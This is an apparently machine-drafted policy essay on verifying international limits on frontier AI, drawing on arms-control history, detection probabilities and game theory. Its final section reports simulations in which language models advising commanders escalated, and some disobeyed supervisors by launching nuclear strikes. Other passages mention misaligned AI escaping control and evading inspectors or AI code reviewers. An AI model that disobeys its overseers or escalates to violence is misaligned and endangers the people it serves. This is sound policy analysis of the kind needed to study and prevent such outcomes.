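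In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance for 3 per cent of its training compute. At that ratio, a developer could distil a model trained with 10^26 operations using 3 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. The ratio comes from a small language model and may not hold for today's systems. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy, so a threshold that stops anyone from training one still has some effect. A threshold can also miss fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

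That paper quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* takes a milder view and would keep them as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. This fits the evidence better, because frontier developers still use huge amounts of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used in their training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold can identify those runs, though models below it may still be harmful.

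### Whether states could check limits on research

If better methods make a compute limit less effective, an agreement could restrict research into them. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher asks how rival governments could check each other's compliance with such limits, but does not decide exactly which research the limits would ban.

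The main difficulty is that experiments can be small. Barnett's earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), found that about half of the methods it examined behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than the capacity of eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow progress in algorithms. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. It is also probably the case that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier.

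Scher lists 28 methods in four groups. A few of them prevent violations instead of detecting them.

| Target | Methods | Examples | Costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors | Surveillance of scientists and people close to them; lie detectors are unproven for screening |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, software that monitors employees, review before publication | Outsiders see unpublished work; errors and delays can hold back lawful research |
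| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, scanning of users' requests, lists of approved models | Users lose privacy; undeclared chips escape the checks |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Keeping algorithms secret, preventing AI that can do AI research | Less open science; small ideas are hard to keep secret |

Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence as the most promising ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, the best options are automated. For example, an AI reviewer could read a company's code and report only violations. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the review happens every time and that nobody can trick the reviewer.

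Inspectors could also make secret discoveries less useful by checking that training on monitored clusters uses only methods that were already known or are irrelevant to frontier AI. A hidden laboratory might find a better algorithm on a handful of chips, but it could not use that algorithm on the largest clusters without exposing itself.

Under the strictest measures, researchers might have to register their plans, submit results for approval before publication and work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Legal penalties might be as effective as inspections. Scher guesses that criminalising restricted research would reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

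Automation makes the problem harder because, once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. However, monitoring AI systems raises fewer privacy objections than monitoring scientists.

In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher described verification as one of the plan's weak points, and remains uncertain whether it would work. This uncertainty is serious because limits on research are meant to compensate for a weakening compute threshold, but the research that is hardest to detect runs on the small clusters the threshold misses. The limits would also be hard to write, because researchers could keep disputing which work advances general AI capabilities.

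### Earlier attempts to restrict knowledge

Scher's talk gives several precedents for restricting research, mostly American. They differ in what they restricted and how well they stood up to challenge.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes furthest, because under its "born secret" doctrine, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The doctrine's main test came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The case ended in a district court without a binding ruling, so it is still unclear whether the doctrine is constitutional.

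The United States also tried to control the export of encryption software and algorithms. In *Bernstein v. United States*, an appeals court treated computer code as protected speech, but it later withdrew the decision, so that ruling isn't binding either. Encryption may be the closer parallel to AI because companies wanted it for ordinary business, as they now want better AI, while bomb designs had almost no civilian market.

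Biologists have accepted restraint in other ways. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they agreed on safety rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, but did not ban the experiments. A similar funding pause for AI would not affect companies that pay for their own research.

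These cases show that democracies sometimes restrict dangerous knowledge, but none required the United States to prove to a rival that its scientists had stopped. The Biological Weapons Convention comes closer because it bans the development of biological weapons everywhere, but it has no inspectors. It bans work towards a weapon, whereas Scher's limits would cover methods that improve civilian products.

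### Waiting until a model becomes part of a weapon

Hickey, who worked at OpenAI at the time, suggests a different answer. Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" treats AI as a single technology that is hard to distinguish and widely integrated. Hickey argues that distinguishability changes between a model's development and its deployment:

- **Inputs** reveal little. Hickey rates algorithms very low, data low and compute low to medium. They are also the least threatening stage, because a state with chips and data does not yet have a weapon.
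- **Capabilities** become harder to classify as models become more general. Long-term planning is useful to a business and to a general. Fine-tuning can turn a civilian model to military use cheaply, although the data for it may reveal the purpose better than the original training data does.
- **Complete systems** are easier to recognise, especially when they include military hardware, which Hickey rates high. Software alone gets a medium rating.
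- **Deployment** can go either way. A drone's model has to run on a small device without delays, so it differs from an office assistant. Models for scientific research may be almost identical in civilian and military laboratories.

The US Aegis missile defence system shows the value of a narrow design. Hickey writes that Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it could do little against Russian missiles and was plainly meant for Iranian ones. A general-purpose model that could learn to track other missiles would be less reassuring, though the interceptors would still have a limited range.

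Hickey therefore prefers limits on weapons platforms to limits on the models themselves. Platform limits would preserve most civilian benefits and give inspectors something they can see, though inspectors still couldn't tell which model a weapon contained. Hickey's assessment dates from 2024, when improvements in civilian models brought armed forces only small gains. Platform limits restrain military power less as those improvements become easier to put to military use.

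Specialists concerned with autonomous weapons can wait until a system's purpose is visible in its hardware, but this approach comes too late for the danger that most concerns MIRI. A misaligned system could cause harm from an ordinary data centre without being part of a weapon, and Barnett argues that once such a model exists, no state could prove to others that it had deleted every copy. MIRI's researchers therefore have to set limits during development, when civilian and military work look most alike, and accept that those limits will apply to everyone.

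## How much certainty is enough

A limit on AI training gives inspectors something to count, but they can never be sure they have counted everything. Arms control negotiators accept less than certainty. The US standard is "effective" verification, which broadly means detecting a violation in time to respond. The Aerospace Corporation (2024), a research centre that works on space policy, points out that US policy does not require verification to be foolproof.

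Paul Nitze gave the usual test in the 1980s, while negotiating the INF Treaty. If the other side broke a treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to be able to find out soon enough to respond and deny it any benefit from the violation. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, an essay on a proposed ban on producing bomb material, Secretary of State James Baker later extended the test to patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger.

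The definition leaves open how large a violation must be before it matters, how likely detection has to be, and how long a response takes. AI safety researchers often want stricter standards than arms control experts, because they think one missed training run could cause irreversible damage.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations called this standard "adequate" verification. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended it before the Senate by arguing that a cheater would face a double bind, because cheating small enough to escape notice would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. One senator replied that Mrs Brown might be suspicious if her husband said he had been "adequately faithful", and Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative.

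SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter from a Swedish peace research institute written in the Reagan years, sorts American opinion into three schools:

- The "substantive" school worried only about violations that could change the military balance.
- The "legalistic" school cared about every violation, because small ones showed whether the other side could be trusted and tested American resolve.
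- The "metaphysical" school wanted proof that no cheating had taken place. Its motto was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The statement is true by definition, and no monitoring system could satisfy the people who repeated it.

The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, wanted provisions that would also reduce the number of ambiguous situations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* attacked the older standard for treating Soviet violations as insignificant. One of its examples was the SS-25 missile, which it called a violation of SALT II. INF inspectors later had to tell the SS-25 apart from the SS-20.

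The vocabulary reflected a dispute about military doctrine. SIPRI found that people who thought a secure ability to retaliate was enough could tolerate small violations, while people who believed a slight nuclear advantage brought political influence could not. AI specialists now disagree similarly about the value of a small lead.

Even the tolerant standard was hard to defend in public. One proposal to end production of bomb material would have accepted monitoring that could miss secret production equal to 1 per cent of the US stockpile each year. This might hardly affect the strategic balance, but SIPRI calculated that it was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown expected any president who called this adequate to end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

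### Enough material for one bomb

The IAEA tries to stop a state from building its first bomb, so it has to look for much smaller quantities. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* applies the same test of military significance to non-proliferation and concludes that the margin for error there must be quite small.

The agency's unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Its planners also estimate the conversion time, or how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The table takes its amounts and conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary and its detection goals from the 2001 edition.

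| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, the IAEA's goal for how quickly to detect a diversion equals the longest estimated time needed to convert the material into weapon components. For metal, the goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the components in ten days, about three weeks before the next inspection was due. It would still have to assemble the weapon and could expect discovery soon afterwards, so the goal is more useful for deterrence than for early warning.

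The 2001 edition also gives detection probabilities for the agency's accounting checks. A "high" probability is 90 per cent and a "low" one is 20 per cent. Statisticians usually set the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, to limit the number of discrepancies inspectors must investigate.

### Three inspections or seven

Somebody had to choose these figures, even though they look technical. The choice was more visible in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the places where suspicious tremors started. The United States had originally wanted 10 to 20 visits, according to Science for Peace (1984), a Canadian group.

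The value of the four extra inspections is hard to estimate. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. They would find the test 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. If ten of the tremors were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 50 per cent with three visits and 81 per cent with seven. Seismic data would help inspectors choose better than at random, but neither government could calculate which of these odds was good enough.

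Daley therefore describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive show that world opinion, pressure from allies and fear of proliferation also influenced the American position. The two sides still disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language as well, and they eventually left underground tests out of the treaty.

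Gallagher studied test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton in *The Politics of Verification*. As Daley summarises the argument, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, because instruments have limits and evasion has drawbacks. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, so adequate verification is a matter of political agreement.

Both sides of the test-ban debate used cavity decoupling to support their case. This means muffling a bomb's seismic signal by setting it off in a large enough underground chamber. The effect is real, but estimates of how useful it would be to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging, and whether radioactive gas would escape. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made evasion easiest and argued that any remaining possibility ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard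 it would be to build the chamber and hide the work, and what would happen to a country that was caught. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article with the same title as Gallagher's book, argues that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in US monitoring. It says the main obstacle was that several US administrations were unwilling to face the question of whether to stop testing.

The same argument returned in February 2026, when a senior State Department official accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for more (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Another official saw "very little possibility" that that day's tremor was anything but a single explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. The CTBTO, which runs the global network of test sensors, had recorded two very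 small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO 2026). Both were far below the 500 tonnes of TNT at which it can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images and called the public evidence inconclusive. CSIS added that China must have used decoupling if the American claim was right.

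Negotiators of a compute limit should expect similar disputes. They would have to decide how large a secret run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and how to total the computing power used in a run split across several sites. Daley warns that opponents could present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. To make this harder, Daley wants experts to test such claims against threats agreed in advance, with disclosed funding, independent replication and published margins of error. A jointly trusted panel would handle tests that might teach others how to cheat. Such testing could settle how well a method of evasion works, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

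### Why one missed run might be too many

Mauricio Baker argues for strict verification on grounds that most arms control experts would recognise. If monitoring is weak, states have less to fear from cheating, more reason to cheat first in case the other side does, and a better chance of finishing the violation before anyone stops them. States therefore need to catch violators quickly and reliably.

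MIRI's researchers have a further reason to be strict. A hidden missile does no damage until a government fires it, and inspectors who find it later can have it destroyed. But if a secret training run produces a misaligned system that escapes human control, finding the data centre afterwards may not help, and someone may already have copied the model. One part of a three-part test in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats, is whether timely remedies could reverse the damage from a violation. An AI agreement would probably fail that part unless inspectors could find a dangerous run before it ended.

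Governments may worry more about a rival than about misalignment. A secret training run could give one country a lead that the others never make up. How much certainty these governments need depends on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive.

How long a lead would last also affects who would sign. Daley expects monitoring to appeal to two governments that both think a lead would be temporary, since each would gain a warning. If the lead could become permanent, the trailing country would welcome monitoring, but the leading country would lose its advantage by accepting it. An agreement may therefore be least likely when a lead could become permanent, which is also when certainty matters most.

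### Whether a short lead would be decisive

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume that even a large lead in AI would not let one nuclear power defeat another. Before nuclear weapons, a country with a bigger economy could build a bigger army and overrun its neighbour. But a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and economic growth from AI would not change that.

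AI could overturn nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. The attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test in advance. With 200 targets and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, there would still be an 87 per cent chance that at least one survived. Decoys would make the task harder.

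An opponent could also get around a better defence by using missiles that change course unpredictably or by smuggling bombs into the country. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences. Fearon concludes that the United States has less reason to panic about China developing artificial general intelligence first. On this view, inspectors could miss some secret training runs without disaster, just as they could miss a few hidden missiles under SALT.

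The best reply is that Fearon's countermeasures, such as isolating command systems from outside networks and making weapons harder to find, take time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, a lead could grow while the rival was still reacting. Suppose one laboratory reaches this point six months before another. If its research then runs at 1.5 times the normal pace, it does nine months' work before the other reaches the same point. At ten times the pace, it does five years' work, which could be enough to find weaknesses in a nuclear force faster than its owner could repair them.

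Fearon's case does not rule this out, but it identifies a bottleneck. Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production and trained troops, and faster research would not speed these up as much. In the same volume, Karl Mueller expects armed forces to need more than a few years to integrate artificial general intelligence after it arrives. Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s, while Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Both forecasts appeared in September 2025, and progress since then has made the earlier date look more realistic.

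The comparison with hidden missiles has other gaps. Fearon accepts that an early lead could help a country seize territory in a limited war, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and that alone might lead a government to cheat. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security, so the chapter does not answer MIRI. Finally, Mueller and Brundage both warn that a government might attack if it believed, even mistakenly, that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

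Nuclear deterrence has an eighty-year record, while a runaway AI lead is still a forecast. This supports Fearon's position on whether a nuclear power could be conquered, but a secret lead could still be valuable enough to tempt a government.

### What six imperfect checks add up to

Verification designers try to make up for weak methods by combining them, as Baker and colleagues do with their six layers. If six independent checks each catch half of all violations, the probability that a violation escapes all six is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6 per cent.

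Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a single flaw defeats all six. For example, a government might hide an entire site and isolate everyone who works there, leaving nothing to inspect and nobody to interview. The chance of a miss becomes

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 1/64 = 0.2125

or about 21 per cent. Adding four more checks of the same kind would reduce this only to 20.1 per cent. Reducing the chance of the shared flaw to 5 per cent would bring it down to 6.5 per cent. Designers should therefore worry less about the number of checks than about what could make them all fail together.

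Whether 21 per cent is acceptable depends on what the checks are for. If the purpose is to deter a calculating government, cheating does not pay as long as

(1 − m) × L > m × G

where m is the chance of a miss, G is the gain from cheating undetected, and L is the loss from being caught. With m at 21 per cent, the loss has to be at least 27 per cent of the gain. Most Cold War negotiators could have accepted that. SIPRI even mentions the view that a 30 per cent chance of detection might be enough to deter a secret nuclear test. However, a miss rate of 21 per cent falls short of the IAEA's "high" standard, which allows 10 per cent. And if a secret lead in AI would be decisive, G may be so large that no threatened penalty is big enough.

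Someone who fears an irreversible accident has to consider every attempt made while the agreement lasts. With ten attempts and fully independent checks, the chance of at least one miss is 15 per cent. If the shared flaw is present in all ten attempts or in none, the chance is 32 per cent. Both figures are alarming for an outcome as bad as human extinction, although not every missed run would produce a dangerous system.

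But Brown's answer to the senator applies here too. MIRI's researchers believe that unrestricted development would probably end in catastrophe, so by their own reasoning a treaty that misses some runs is much better than none. They would have reason to accept a 21 per cent miss rate while working to reduce it. A government that leads in AI and does not share their fear would compare the treaty with continuing the race, and might reject the same miss rate. The Foreign Service Journal also warns about "feel-good verification", which gives only the illusion of meaningful action, and a 21 per cent miss rate would be more dangerous if governments believed it was 1.6 per cent.

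### The price of false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that inspectors act when any one of the six checks finds something. That keeps misses low but produces many false alarms. If each check wrongly accuses an honest site 5 per cent of the time, the upper limit the IAEA usually set, at least one of the six will do so 26 per cent of the time. Inspectors could wait until two or three checks agree:

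| Checks that must agree | Missed violations, fully independent checks | Missed violations, 20% chance of a shared flaw | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 21% | 26% |
| 2 | 11% | 29% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 34% | 48% | 0.2% |

Suppose inspectors review 200 compliant data centres every month. If one failed check is enough to raise an alarm, they will have about 53 false alarms a month, compared with six or seven if it takes two.

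Cold War experience suggests that false alarms can do political damage. SIPRI points out that the legalistic school's insistence on catching every small violation inevitably raised the false alarm rate and strained treaties. An alarm about a data centre would also lead to demands for more access, which the owner may have good reasons to resist. MIRI's researchers might accept dozens of investigations a month to avoid missing one dangerous run. An arms control expert who expects a small violation to do little harm would probably wait until a second check confirmed the alarm.

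Inspectors could also respond to the first alarm with a quick, limited follow-up and make an accusation only if a second kind of evidence supports it. That would reduce the political damage but take more time.

### The time left to respond

Detection is useful only if enough time remains to act. Suppose a secret run lasts 90 days, inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding it each month, and governments need two months to respond. The inspectors have an 87.5 per cent chance of finding the run before it ends. But only a discovery in the first month leaves enough time to respond, so the chance of stopping the run is 50 per cent.

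Slower training runs are easier to stop because inspectors have more time to find them. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would take about eight years to perform 10^26 operations. If inspectors have only a 5 per cent chance of finding the site each month and need two months to respond, they have a 99 per cent chance of finding it in time. With 1,000 B200s using 8-bit arithmetic, the run takes 21 months and the chance falls to 62 per cent. Better training methods would lower that chance further by reducing the number of operations a dangerous model needs. The same inspectors could therefore meet the standard when an agreement is signed and fail it a few years later.

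The two communities may also disagree about when breakout happens. If the threat is military, there might still be time to respond after training ends, because an armed force needs years to put a new model to use. If the threat is a misaligned system, there may be no time, because the model can run as soon as it is finished. The IAEA can count on at least a few days between the theft of plutonium and a finished bomb component. In Daley's phrase, finding a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

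The United States took more than five years to make public its accusation about the 2020 tremor in China. Daley wants chips to report while a training run is still in progress, and inspectors to have a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, so that there is time to respond.

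## Whose intentions are in doubt, the rival state's or the AI's

Arms control experts mostly suspect the rival government. They assume that it knows what weapons it has and may lie about them, so an inspector's job is to find out what that government already knows. AI safety researchers suspect the AI system as well. Its developer may answer every question honestly and still not know what the system will do, so an inspector may need to learn more than the developer knows.

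Verification serves different purposes depending on whether the suspect is a rival state or an AI. A government that expects inspectors to catch it may decide not to cheat. Nobody can count on the same threat to deter a misaligned AI, because nobody knows its aims. Verification would instead have to show that the AI is safe, or confirm that nobody is building systems so powerful that their safety can't be shown. MIRI's draft treaty takes the second approach.

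### The case that China would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that American law would hold US companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. In their view, China already treats trade agreements this way, gaining access to foreign markets while blocking enforcement at home.

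They also say that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. This second reason does not imply that China would cheat, because a country that is behind could benefit from a limit that both sides kept, and would lose that benefit if the leading country caught it cheating and withdrew.

Dodge and Hochberg's main precedents are the Treaty of Versailles and arms control with the Soviet Union. The other parties to Versailles knew that Germany was rearming but lacked the will to stop it, so better detection would not have helped. Dodge and Hochberg argue that American institutions kept the United States from cheating on its agreements with the Soviet Union, while Washington often had to rely on a deceptive opponent to keep its word. They want the United States to deny its adversaries the technology and develop its own as fast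 as possible. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the article's section on the current state of AI, but their case against China does not depend on that section.

Colin Gray, a strategist who helped to found the institute, made the general argument behind this case. In the early 1970s he wrote that the arms race is about politics. States arm because their aims conflict, so limiting the weapons leaves the conflict in place. In a 1992 book he added that the hostility that makes states need arms control also keeps them from agreeing on it, so the states that can agree hardly need it.

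The historical record only partly supports Gray's paradox. Washington and Moscow signed the first SALT agreements in 1972 while they were backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. A defender of the paradox could reply that those agreements left both countries free to add thousands of warheads. The INF Treaty is stronger evidence against the paradox because it eliminated a class of missiles, though relations were already improving by then.

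### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the case that best supports Dodge and Hochberg, though they do not discuss it. In late 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) describes 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

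Britain's draft of the convention provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators took it out. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) explains that this left a consultation process and a procedure for complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The convention came into force in 1975. The first major defector from the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in October 1989. He had directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The programme continued after it was exposed. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and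 promised to abolish it, but kept the officials who had run it. Russia agreed that year to open its military biological sites, then dragged out the negotiations until they collapsed in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

This history supports Dodge and Hochberg's claims that a government can sign a treaty while preparing to break it, and that catching the government may not be enough to stop it. But the convention had no inspectors, so the case cannot show that inspections fail.

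As Mauricio Baker found for nuclear treaties, agreements with better monitoring have a better record, though not a perfect one. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation six years later. INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. Under New START, the State Department reported no Russian violation until Russia refused to resume inspections.

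The pattern does not prove that inspectors prevented cheating, because a government that means to cheat may avoid inspected treaties. If so, offering strong inspections would be one way to test Dodge and Hochberg's claim about China. Acceptance would count against the claim, but refusal would be harder to interpret, since states also turn inspectors away to protect unrelated secrets, as Iraq did in the 1990s.

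### Why both governments might prefer restraint

Dodge and Hochberg assume that China would gain from racing ahead in secret. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that with superintelligence neither side would. They start by accepting two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea:

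1. A rival that saw the United States nearing a decisive advantage would have a reason to attack its data centres and chip factories first. Secrecy offers no escape. If the rival's spies can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if they cannot, the rival has more reason to attack.
2. An AI that could defeat the strongest armed forces would also be a threat to its own country if it escaped control. Losing control would be more likely too, because only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, and that leaves little time to develop safeguards.
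3. If the developers did keep control, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power over their own country. An American victory could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.
4. Both governments should therefore prefer mutual restraint even to winning, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma: each side does best by matching what the other does, whether that is restraint or racing. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat.

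Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with numbers. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the last two figures the wrong way round. As printed, holding back would pay even against a rival that was racing, which contradicts their text.) Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then the better choice when

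10p + 0 × (1 − p) > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

In Katzke and Futerman's argument, inspectors reassure a government that would rather not race but fears that the other side will, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model they deter a government that is tempted to cheat. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, and that the main obstacle is political will.

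### What happens if leaders expect to stay in control

The 11 per cent figure depends heavily on the payoffs. The table changes two of them and keeps mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at 1.

| What a government believes | Value of racing alone | Value of holding back alone | Confidence in the rival that it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 0 | 11% |
| It can probably control the AI | 9 | 0 | 50% |
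| Falling behind would be a catastrophe | 2 | −20 | 72% |
| Both of these | 9 | −20 | 95% |
| Winning is better than mutual restraint | 12 | 0 | No level is enough |

In the last row, the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance no longer helps. An agreement would have to rely on catching and punishing violators.

The third row is a problem even for readers who accept every step of the argument. Katzke and Futerman say that the confidence needed falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive than a mutual race. But it also rises with the harm a state would suffer if it alone held back. By their own assumptions, that harm would be extreme, because the rival would have a decisive advantage. Verification may therefore have to be much better than their example suggests.

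Another of their examples shows why confidence in the AI matters so much. In it, American leaders believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which they consider as disastrous as losing control. Racing then carries the smaller risk.

Inspections could reverse that choice by reducing the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20 to 5 per cent. But leaders who put the chance of losing control at only 1 per cent would want the chance of a secret project below 1 per cent. So the more a government trusts its own AI, the more certainty it will demand about its rival. The same applies to the Chinese government, and each government also has to believe that the other takes the danger seriously.

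The Soviet biological weapons programme is hard to explain as a trust dilemma, in which states cheat only because they expect others to. In a disinformation campaign, American agencies used a double agent to send Moscow messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. But after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the messages did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a superintelligence might turn against the government that built it, a danger that biological weapons did not pose in the same way.

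Dodge and Hochberg see AI as something that greatly amplifies a state's power, and their case does not require one decisive invention, so theirs is not quite the view that Katzke and Futerman set out to rebut. James Fearon's argument that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence would also undercut the first assumption of *The Manhattan Trap*. If Fearon is right, a government could expect a useful lead, see little risk in pursuing it, and have no reason to hold back.

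Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They would limit only superintelligence projects, which they think would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI and would not be part of the economy until somebody completed one. If they are right, such projects fall outside Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. Developers are already spreading training over several sites and making it much more efficient, which Katzke and Futerman say could weaken this advantage.

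### Whether uncertainty is the main danger

Two governments could also end up in a conflict that neither wants. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Sarah Kreps argues that instability comes mainly from uncertainty about what rivals can do and intend, more than from the power of AI itself. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how steps a state takes to defend itself can alarm another. If neither can tell defence from preparation for attack, both assume the worst, and striking early may seem sensible. Kreps blames this uncertainty for the repeated crises of the early nuclear era, including those over Korea, Berlin and Cuba.

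AI makes the problem worse because much of the progress happens in data, code and private computing clusters, where outsiders cannot see it. Companies may also move faster than their governments want, and a rival could mistake a commercial decision for a national one. Kreps therefore thinks rapid progress in the open would be safer than a long period of secrecy. Published test results, figures on computing power and energy readings would let rivals follow one another's progress without intrusive inspections. Kreps also hopes artificial general intelligence would help leaders foresee how an opponent might react to, say, a blockade.

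On this view, monitoring is useful even without a limit to enforce. But Kreps admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma of its own, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, sees speed as the danger because racing developers cut corners on safety. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks much too long. If it arrived sooner, the period of uncertainty would be shorter, but there would also be less time to agree on what to disclose.

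The hope that AI will calm crises also depends on whether leaders can rely on it. Kreps acknowledges that AI's errors could build up over a chain of decisions and cause an escalation nobody intended.

### How a state can comply and still have a dangerous AI

Fujimoto and Benz explain why a state's compliance with an arms control agreement does not make its AI safe. In their example, two countries keep such an agreement, but each relies on an AI model to advise its commanders. They cite an experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear options. In a later study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching nuclear strikes. These were simulations, and the models are now old, so the results do not show how often a current system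 would do the same in a real command centre.

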